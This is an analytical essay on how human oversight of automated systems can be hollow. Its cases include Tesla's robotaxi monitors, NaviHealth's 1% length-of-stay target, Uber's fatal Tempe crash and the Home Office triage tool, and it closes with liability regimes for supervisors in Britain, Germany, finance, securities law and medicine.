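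None of these managers supervised a machine, so the fivefold jump doesn't show how many AI overseers have empty titles. But the same incentive applies. Companies benefit from inflating a title when it brings a legal advantage and outsiders can't see the duties behind it, and both conditions are often true of human oversight. The EU AI Act, British data protection law and many American states' rules on medical denials all give companies a reason to appoint a human reviewer. A regulator can read the reviewer's title in seconds, but may need weeks to find out whether that person can change anything.

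### Tesla's safety monitors

A person can also have real power, but less than their title suggests. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee called a "safety monitor" rode in the front passenger seat. Videos from early rides showed monitors with a hand near the door-release button, and a screen with commands to stop the car or make it pull over. But a person in that seat has no pedals and can't properly steer.

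Being able to stop the car is enough for some failures but not others. Stopping solves the problem if the car is creeping towards a flooded street. But if it has drifted into the oncoming lane at 40 miles an hour, stopping it there may be the worst choice, and the monitor would need to be able to steer.

Tesla seems to have accepted this for faster roads. In September 2025 it moved the monitor into the driver's seat for Austin trips that included a highway. The same job title then covered two different roles, and an auditor with only a staff list couldn't have told them apart.

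In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla had begun giving rides in Austin with no monitor in the car, while other cars there kept their monitors. Only Tesla's remote workers supervise the cars without monitors, and they can drive them only slowly. Assessing Tesla's supervision in 2026 therefore means identifying the car and the kind of trip, then checking what the person assigned to it can physically do.

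### naviHealth's 1% target

At NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, frontline case managers, also called care coordinators, follow patients through their nursing home stays. Most are nurses or therapists. On paper, a coordinator can approve further care alone, but only a doctor can deny it, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). A coordinator who can't tell whether the care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor.

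The target made it harder for case managers to agree to longer stays. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT obtained internal documents showing that in 2022, case managers had to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 the limit fell to less than 1%. The company measured this across each case manager's whole caseload, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101.

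If a case manager has 27 patients, each with a predicted stay of 17 days, the predictions add up to 459 days, and the 1% target leaves fewer than five spare days for the whole group. Ross and Herman describe a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days, but who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Approving those 16 days would take more than three times the spare days available for the group.

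The case manager could make up the difference if other patients left early. But the 2023 target also counted "short stays", including those of patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who became sicker and had to return there could improve the case manager's numbers.

Former employees said that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including possible dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Managers questioned whether people who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining. When a patient appealed, which usually added several days, managers wanted to know what had gone wrong. One training document gave staff an answer for nurses who thought a patient was unsafe to leave: the algorithm had already compared the patient with similar ones, so "Why would this patient be any different?" (A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence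 that would justify a longer stay.)

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so the length-of-stay target may not have been the only reason she was fired. Not every refused extension was clearly wrong, either. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't climb the stairs at home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. She found this humiliating to ask, but she also said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay.

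#### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth says NaviHealth does not use the tool to deny care or give employees an incentive to do so. A spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a case manager missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, but they wouldn't apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone.

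In court, UnitedHealth Group repeats that doctors decide on denials using Medicare's criteria. It also says that coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help set each patient's review dates, but can choose other dates.

This account and the former employees' account may both be largely true. A doctor can honestly apply Medicare's criteria to every file while the target influences which files arrive and when. A coordinator who would otherwise have approved another week may refer the patient to the doctor instead, and any denial is then formally the doctor's decision. So even if UnitedHealth proves that doctors made every denial, the target may still have discouraged coordinators from approving more care, which was the one power they had.

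The coordinators may also affect the doctors through the number of patients they refer. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor. If each coordinator referred two patients a day, a doctor would have 32 files to read, which is about a full day's work at 12 minutes each. If a target doubled the referrals, the doctor would have only six minutes for each file.

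#### Could a fair reviewer meet it?

There are good reasons to compare stays with a prediction. Nursing homes have sometimes kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare was paying. Most patients want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several of the former employees Ross and Herman interviewed found the algorithm useful and objected only to how the company applied it. If all of a case manager's patients stay twice as long as predicted, it is reasonable to ask why.

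A 1% margin is tiny given how much recovery times vary. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, but individual stays differ from its predictions with a standard deviation of five days, and the differences are independent. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of 5 × √27, or about 26 days, while the target allows fewer than five. An ordinary case manager with ordinary patients would miss it about 43% of the time by chance. Over a year, the same case manager might see 580 patients. Chance would then matter less, but the case manager would still miss the target about a fifth of the time.

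I assumed a typical spread of five days, and a smaller spread would make the target easier to meet. But with numbers close to these, a missed target is poor evidence that someone has been too generous. Staff who know that bad luck could make them miss the target also have a reason to build a margin early by sending home patients whose cases could go either way.

#### What the courts have decided

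In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed all but the two contract claims because federal Medicare law overrides the patients' other claims. In June he clarified that the remaining claims cover only breaches of the plan documents. The court will therefore decide who made the decisions, not whether the patients medically needed more days.

On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on staff evaluation, pay and discipline. UnitedHealth had already provided material on medical directors, but the patients wanted to see the measures that applied to the staff who deal with patients, so the order also covers coordinators. It goes back to November 2017, some twenty months before UnitedHealth's plans began using nH Predict, so the patients' lawyers can compare staff incentives before and after the plans adopted the tool. The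 court refused to order the release of the tool's source code or of every employee's disciplinary record.

The order mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using NaviHealth and nH Predict. That increase reflects everything that changed when NaviHealth took over, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a target for case managers.

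The case is still some way from a verdict. In May 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* reset the deadlines for class certification, when a judge decides whether the named patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The dispute in August over UnitedHealth's pleadings concerned a new defence based on "filed rates", the principle that courts shouldn't second-guess prices filed with a regulator. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, the company asked to add this defence more than a year after the deadline. Potter reports that Humana, an insurer that also used NaviHealth, faces a similar class action.

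### A bonus for agreeing

Targets can do the same damage without any threat of dismissal. Suppose a reviewer handles 500 cases a month, the system is wrong in 4% of them, and the company pays a bonus to anyone who agrees with the system at least 98% of the time. The system makes 20 errors, but the reviewer can override only ten outputs and still get the bonus. Even a reviewer who spots every error and never rejects a correct output has to let the other ten stand. If the errors arrive evenly and the reviewer corrects them as they come, the reviewer reaches the limit about halfway through the month and has to leave every later error uncorrected to get the bonus.

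More generally, if the system is wrong in a share e of cases and the bonus requires agreement in a share a, the largest share of errors that a reviewer can correct without losing the bonus is

(1 − a) / e,

or all of them if this comes to more than 1.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors in 500 cases | Overrides allowed | Most errors the reviewer can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 100% |
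| 2% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 4% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 8% | 40 | 10 | 25% |

A 98% agreement target is fairly harmless while the system is good, which is probably when the company chose it. It does the most harm when the system gets worse, because supervisors may still override only 2% of its decisions even as more of them are wrong. The agreement rate will stay at 98%, so a manager who watches only that figure will see nothing wrong.

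The bonus also has a sharp cutoff, because a reviewer loses all of it at the eleventh override and nothing more at the twelfth. An auditor could therefore apply the method Cohen and colleagues used on job advertisements, by counting how many reviewers made eight, nine, ten, eleven and twelve overrides each month. If many stop at ten and hardly any at eleven, the bonus is probably influencing some decisions. This needs records from a lot of reviewers, since a cluster among six people could easily be a coincidence.

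Paying per file has a similar effect. A contractor who is paid $2 per file earns $10 an hour by spending 12 minutes on each one and $60 an hour by spending two. Nobody has told the contractor to agree with the machine, but it is difficult to find a reason to disagree in two minutes, and writing up a disagreement takes time that the contractor could spend on the next file.

#### The case for having some target

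An employer shouldn't ignore how often reviewers override the system. Suppose one reviewer rejects 60 of those 500 outputs although only 20 are wrong. At least 40 of the rejections are mistakes, and they harm people just as the system's errors do. If another reviewer rejects 15, what happens to an applicant depends on who reviews the file. A prejudiced reviewer can also use overrides to treat some applicants worse than others. Comparing reviewers' overrides is one of the few ways to notice these problems.

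The comparison should lead someone to read the files before cutting a reviewer's pay, though. UnitedHealth says a missed target prompts a closer look at the reasons. That would be reasonable if supervisors did look at the reasons and accepted the good ones, but the former employees say they didn't. An employer can make the promise more credible by also reading the files of reviewers who almost never disagree with the system, and by having someone who hasn't seen the system's recommendation judge whether the decision was right. A bonus based on that judgment would reward a correct override as much as a correct approval.

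### When only disagreement needs a reason

A procedure can discourage disagreement even without a financial incentive. The British Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases for officials to act on. In November 2024 The Guardian reported on documents about the tool that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but didn't have to explain why they accepted one.

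The Home Office replied that the tool isn't AI because it follows fixed rules and does not learn from data. Cigna defended its claims software in much the same way, and the distinction matters just as little here, since an official can defer to a list of rules as easily as to a neural network. The Home Office also said that the tool helps staff prioritise their work while a person remains responsible for every decision. That may well be true, but the person responsible can still make most of those decisions by pressing whichever button is quicker.

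If accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds and rejecting one requires an explanation that takes five minutes to write, an official who doubts six recommendations in a day needs half an hour to reject them all. With a backlog waiting, the official will probably reject the two or three that look worst and accept the rest, even if the Home Office never tells anyone to agree more often.

Still, abolishing the written explanation would be a mistake. Without it, the people who maintain the tool can't learn what it gets wrong, and nobody can check whether an official is rejecting recommendations out of laziness or bias. That check matters because these cases can affect whether somebody has to leave the country.

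A fairer procedure would ask officials for a reason whether they accept or reject the system's recommendation. One sentence is enough for most cases, and officials could write a full explanation for a random sample of acceptances, say one in ten. This would take more staff time, but it would give the office some evidence that officials had read the files they approved. That evidence is useful to anyone who later has to show that a human took a meaningful part in the decision.

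### What overseers say about the work

Sometimes supervisors can object without being punished, but their objections change nothing. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

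The tutors had a lot of freedom in how and when they did this, and found the workload manageable. But they also called the work "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and they didn't know whether it had any effect. One said the problem was that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another described catching the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit", so the task could be satisfying when it seemed to matter. An employer who asked only about freedom and workload would have concluded that the job was well designed.

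Their doubts about the effect were justified. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed what students saw, so the team used it to alter the assistant only once. In week nine, they rewrote its instructions to keep explanations short and give away less in hints. This was sensible, but it left the tutors with no influence over the assistant for most of the semester. They could decide how to write their comments but had almost none of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

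At the same time, Faas and colleagues gave the tutors a better interface, which let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. The tutors liked choosing and sharing conversations, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards. But they remained unsure whether their feedback made a difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't resolve this doubt unless the organisation connects the overseers' comments to the system's behaviour.

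The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realised they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. They asked for guidance so that everyone would be "on the same page". Somebody responsible for the course had to decide, for example, how much of an answer the assistant should give away. Until then, giving the tutors more power would have led to more inconsistent changes.

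Eight tutors on one course can't show how overseers feel in general. They had only about three weeks with the new interface, and a bad hint in a statistics exercise does less harm than wrongly ending a nursing home stay. But the study does show that people can be comfortable in an oversight job, with reasonable hours and plenty of freedom, while having very little effect on the system.

#### Pay and outsourcing

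Low-status reviewers may have even less effect. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that many systems marketed as autonomous depend on people who quietly correct them, such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short-term contracts. When these workers flag an error, the company treats the flag as training data rather than as a professional's objection. The workers keep correcting errors whose causes they have no authority to fix, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. Like Green, Medsker and Virmani think a required review step can shield the organisation from blame.

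This plausibly describes some jobs, but it is an argument without figures on how much reviewers earn or how often companies outsource the work. When the work is outsourced, a contractor in another country may not know the engineers, and the contracting firm may worry that frequent objections will annoy its client. Even so, Waymo's overseas assistants can determine what a car does next.

Modest pay doesn't prove that someone lacks power. A school crossing guard earns little but can stop a lorry, because drivers have to obey the sign. The water company's repair crews often stopped jobs without being anyone's boss. High pay doesn't guarantee power either, since the NaviHealth reviewer who reportedly wasn't reading everything was a physician. Pay is worth asking about mainly because of the conditions the employer attaches to it. Someone on a monthly contract, whose renewal depends on how many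 files they close, will find it hard to say no even if they have broad power to do so.

### Questions that expose an empty title

An auditor who suspects that a supervisor lacks the authority their title implies should ask the supervisor and their manager the same questions separately, and ask each for an example from the past three months.

- When did you last reject what the system recommended, and was your decision still in force a week later?
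- If you disagreed with the next ten cases, what would happen to your pay, your rating or your contract?
- If the system became twice as unreliable next month, could you correct all the extra errors you found and still meet your targets?
- How long does it take to agree, and how long does it take to disagree? (The auditor should sit beside the supervisor and time both.)
- Who decides what counts as a wrong output, and where have they written it down?
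- What has somebody changed in the system because of something you reported?
- What would the organisation have to stop doing if your position didn't exist?

A good supervisor may struggle with the first question if the system worked well and there was nothing to reject, but they should still be able to answer the others. If the manager answers the last one by naming a law that requires the position, and neither the manager nor the supervisor can think of a decision that would have been different without the supervisor, the title probably carries no authority.

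## Matching liability to control

A supervisor whose title carries no real authority can still take the blame when the system fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame and protects the technological system instead, despite having had only limited control over what it did.

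### Elish's cases

In March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes didn't work because someone had left them closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

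A presidential commission wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. But they made the wrong decisions because their instruments gave misleading readings. Managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing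 them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered none. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the software error. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the first days after a famous accident, when reporters have a person to describe but no technical findings.

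These cases illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. The Air France case is also disputable, because the pilots had enough information and the correct response to a stall is one of the first things a pilot learns. Elish accepts this, and agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't answer to society. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out errors by designers and managers.

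Elish writes about blame, not legal liability, but her argument suggests a legal principle: nobody should be held liable for what they could not foresee or prevent. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a responsibility gap, where people helped to cause a harm without enough control to deserve blame, from a liability gap, where the victims are left with the loss. A law that did no more than excuse blameless people would close the responsibility gap but create a liability gap. Somebody has to pay Herzberg's family or Frances Walter's nursing home even if nobody deserves punishment, and it should usually be the company that chose to use the system.

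### The case for personal liability

The opposing view is that supervisors are careful when they have something to lose. A doctor who can sign fifty denials in ten seconds at no personal risk has little reason to open a patient's file. Companies can also treat fines as a business expense and blame the software, which is harder if a named person has to explain their own actions.

Some evidence supports this. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which students made fewer automation-related errors in a simulated flight task if they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s, when new marriage laws shielded part of a banker's household wealth from his debts if he married after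 the change. Banks run by men with this protection borrowed more and lost more in the depression that followed.

Fear of punishment makes people hide mistakes. After Denmark made air traffic controllers' incident reports confidential and largely protected those who filed them from punishment, the number of reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 (Nørbjerg 2003). Fear can also make people take useless precautions. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan 1996) found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients was 5 to 9% lower in American states that limited malpractice liability, without substantially more deaths or complications.

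These findings are compatible. The bankers could decide how much their banks borrowed, so putting their wealth at risk influenced that decision. An air traffic controller can't redesign a confusing procedure, and punishing the controller mostly keeps needed information from the people who can. Personal liability therefore seems most useful for people who control the risk, and only for the part they control.

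### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

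According to the federal investigation report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her personal phone was streaming a television show the whole time. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

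Vasquez told the investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records show that she hadn't. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers later said she was reading Uber's staff messages on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide between the two accounts.

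Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had started training for the second seat and switched to working alone that October. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who might have spotted a hazard. A colleague in the next seat would also have discouraged Vasquez from watching television.

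#### What the car detected

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | Signal to Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each change | None |
| 1.5 | Found an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it | None |
| 1.2 | Found that steering around it was no longer possible, and suppressed braking for one second | None |
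| 0.2 | Began to slow the car gradually | An audible alert |

Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operator training covered such crossings.

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could avoid the crash entirely. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking might have made the impact less severe. Uber had also set Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Volvo's emergency braking avoided hitting her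 in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

#### What the investigators found

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

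Uber recorded its operators on camera, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

#### The prosecution

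The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to another county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. Jones Day (2019) noted that the office gave no further explanation. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

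Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber shared the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also given her work to do on a tablet, although the tablet played no part in the crash.

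### How far the crash fits Elish's account

Vasquez had working brakes, a steering wheel, training and enough time. She knew that Uber banned phones, and she could foresee that a test car might fail to stop for someone. Whatever she was looking at, she could have prevented the death by looking up. The operators at Three Mile Island had much less chance of responding correctly, so calling Vasquez simply a moral crumple zone would stretch the term.

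People are bad at monitoring automation, and the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. This reduces her blame somewhat, but less than if her attention had drifted after 19 uneventful minutes, because the show was already playing when the trip began.

Elish's account fits everyone else better. Uber could also have foreseen and prevented the death, in several ways. When it resumed testing nine months later, it had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera that sounded a chime if the operator looked away for several seconds, left Volvo's brakes switched on and removed the one-second pause. Some of this took engineering work, but the second person required only a salary. Yet only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Blame also fell on her early, as Elish would expect. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber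 was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver.

Uber lost money and its permission to test in Arizona, and what its managers did may not have been a crime under Arizona law. Because Polk gave no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the law prevented criminal charges.

How much of the loss a company bears can determine whether it pays for a safety measure. Suppose, for illustration, that a second operator costs $60,000 a year for each car and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 million accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $100,000 a year, so a company that bears the whole loss will hire the second operator. If it bears only half, it expects to save $50,000 and won't hire one. Making the sole operator pay the other half might persuade her to put her phone away, but she still couldn't hire a second operator.

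### Britain: immunity for the person in the seat

The British *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge" for someone who is in a vehicle and in a position to control it while an authorised self-driving feature is driving. During that time, the user commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, the authorised self-driving entity is legally responsible. This is a company that answers for how the vehicle drives and must appear on a public register, according to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. If the vehicle needs nobody on board, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys.

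The immunity follows control quite closely. It ends if the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, where the user chooses to leave the car, or the user's own fitness to drive, so a drunk user can still commit an offence. It also doesn't apply if the user has tampered with the car to make the feature work where it shouldn't. A user who switches on the feature when the car is obviously in a dangerous state can go to prison for up to two years, or for life if someone dies.

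The Act also covers the handover from car to user. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel half a second before the collision. The user remains immune for the result of what the car did, unless their own driving after taking over fell below that of a careful and competent driver. A similar rule would have suited the Air France pilots' case, because it judges people by what they could do in the situation they took over from the machine.

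One weakness is that the user generally has to prove the immunity applies, by showing that the feature was engaged and that no request to take over had expired. Most people could do that only with the vehicle's records. In UK Parliament's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the government said that insurers will need time-stamped data showing whether the system was active. Users need quick access to the same data.

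The Act wouldn't have helped Vasquez, because her test car wasn't an authorised vehicle and its safety depended on her watching. This immunity also doesn't cover remote assistants, because a user-in-charge has to be inside the vehicle. Those workers' risk of prosecution depends heavily on whether prosecutors look first at the licensed operator.

Nobody can rely on the immunity yet. The part of the Act on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). In June the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles for authorising vehicles. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for the full scheme. Restrictions on marketing driver-assistance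 systems as self-driving will take effect earlier, on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions should reduce the number of drivers who wrongly believe that someone else is responsible for the car.

### Germany: insurance for the technical supervisor

In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle is strictly liable for damage it causes, so the victim doesn't have to prove anyone was careless. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the technical supervisor, who can release manoeuvres or switch the vehicle off remotely, is exempt from the special liability that German law places on drivers. The supervisor is liable only under the ordinary law of negligence. The keeper may try to recover its losses from the manufacturer.

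A supervisor who carelessly approves a bad manoeuvre could still face a ruinous claim. The 2021 law therefore also requires the keeper's compulsory insurance to cover the technical supervisor. The insurance pays the victim, and the supervisor doesn't have to find a personal policy for a job that is new to almost every insurer.

However, a German supervisor whose carelessness kills someone could still be prosecuted, even with insurance, and has no protection comparable to the British immunity. The British system also relies on insurance, because the responsible company could go bankrupt. According to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, self-driving entities and operators will need business insurance on top of motor insurance.

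### British finance: naming the manager in advance

Since 2016, British financial regulators have required each senior manager at a bank to have a written statement of their responsibilities, and they later extended this requirement to most other financial firms. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that the manager didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament had planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

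The computer failure at the bank TSB is a test case. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new platform, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he hadn't done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Abarca didn't write the faulty configuration, but he could have demanded better evidence before the launch, so it made much more sense to penalize him than the staff answering the phones.

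A written statement of responsibilities prevents the arguments about who was in charge that follow most accidents. It could also leave a manager to take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent, if a firm gave them "responsibility for AI" but no budget and no power to delay a launch. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection, since it is hard to fault a manager for not taking steps that the firm made impossible.

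| Design | Who answers | What protects the individual | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| British vehicles | The licensed company, while the car drives itself | Immunity from driving offences | Remote staff and test drivers |
| German vehicles | The keeper, regardless of fault | Compulsory insurance | Criminal charges |
| British finance | The firm and a named senior manager | The regulator must prove a lack of reasonable steps | Managers with duties but no power |

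In the United States, the FAA's Part 108 proposal for drones would likewise shift responsibility towards the company.

### The Gutfreund test

American securities law instead determines after the event who was in fact the supervisor. In 1991 Paul Mozer, who ran the government bond desk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, admitted to his superiors that he had submitted a false bid in a Treasury auction. The bank's chairman, John Gutfreund, and two other executives learned of this in April. So did its chief legal officer, Donald Feuerstein, who told them that the bid was probably a crime and they should report it. For months nobody reported it or restrained Mozer, who made more false bids.

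The SEC penalised the three executives for failing to supervise Mozer. It brought no charge against Feuerstein, but used its 1992 report on the case to explain when someone like him would count as a supervisor. A person is a supervisor if, on the facts, they had enough "responsibility, ability or authority" to affect the conduct of the employee who broke the rules. A legal or compliance job alone doesn't make someone a supervisor. Once senior managers had brought Feuerstein into their response, he shared responsibility for making sure that the firm acted. If the managers did nothing, he might have had to go to the board, resign or tell the regulator.

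#### Compliance officers

The test worried compliance officers, because the more useful their advice was, the more likely they were to count as supervisors. Theodore Urban, for example, was general counsel of the brokerage Ferris, Baker Watts. He raised concerns about a broker and recommended firing him, but the business side kept the broker on. In 2010 an SEC judge held that Urban was the broker's supervisor, because people at the firm generally followed his advice, but cleared him because he had acted reasonably. The SEC's commissioners split evenly on appeal in 2012 and dismissed the case, which left the judge's reasoning without legal force.

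Urban could influence most decisions at the firm, but not the one at issue. A test based on general influence may therefore make someone liable for a failure they had no control over. SEC staff guidance from 2013 is more precise. Its factors include whether the person could have stopped the violation from continuing, and whether they knew, or should have known, that supervising was their job.

#### When the employee is a machine

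The statute behind the test punishes failures to supervise another person who breaks the law. A trading algorithm isn't a person, so the test doesn't directly apply to someone who supervised only software. The SEC would have to find a human offender whom somebody failed to supervise, or charge the firm under a rule about its controls, as it did with Knight Capital.

The test is still useful by analogy. With nH Predict, it would shift attention from the medical director whose name is on the denial to whoever could change the tool or the 1% target. It would also stop a company from escaping liability by giving a junior employee the title "AI oversight lead" while an executive made the decisions.

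However, the "or" in "responsibility, ability or authority" could make the test too broad, because ability alone might satisfy it. Almost any engineer with a password can shut down a server. The technicians at Knight could, but no procedure told them when to do it. If ability were enough, the test would make them supervisors of a system that nobody had authorised them to stop. A sensible version for machines would require the ability and the authority to affect what the system did, and enough information to know that it was going wrong. Responsibility on paper shouldn't substitute for any of these.

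### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Doctors are in a different position because the law already holds them personally liable. American malpractice law generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI recommendations. A doctor who follows an unusual recommendation that turns out to be wrong is probably liable. A doctor who rejects an unusual recommendation that was right probably isn't, because the patient still received standard care. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, which wastes much of the tool's value when it is better than the standard. If good doctors come to rely on such tools, the standard may change, and ignoring one could become negligent.

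English law similarly asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported the decision, provided their reasoning is logical. In the EU, patients should soon find it easier to claim from the maker instead. A new directive on defective products treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient claiming under the directive has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

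In an American malpractice trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was reasonable, and ordinary people don't reason quite as the doctrine suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story about a patient harmed by a drug dose. If the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. If it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar advantage. On this evidence, juries may be less likely to find doctors liable for following unusual advice than Price and colleagues' analysis implies.

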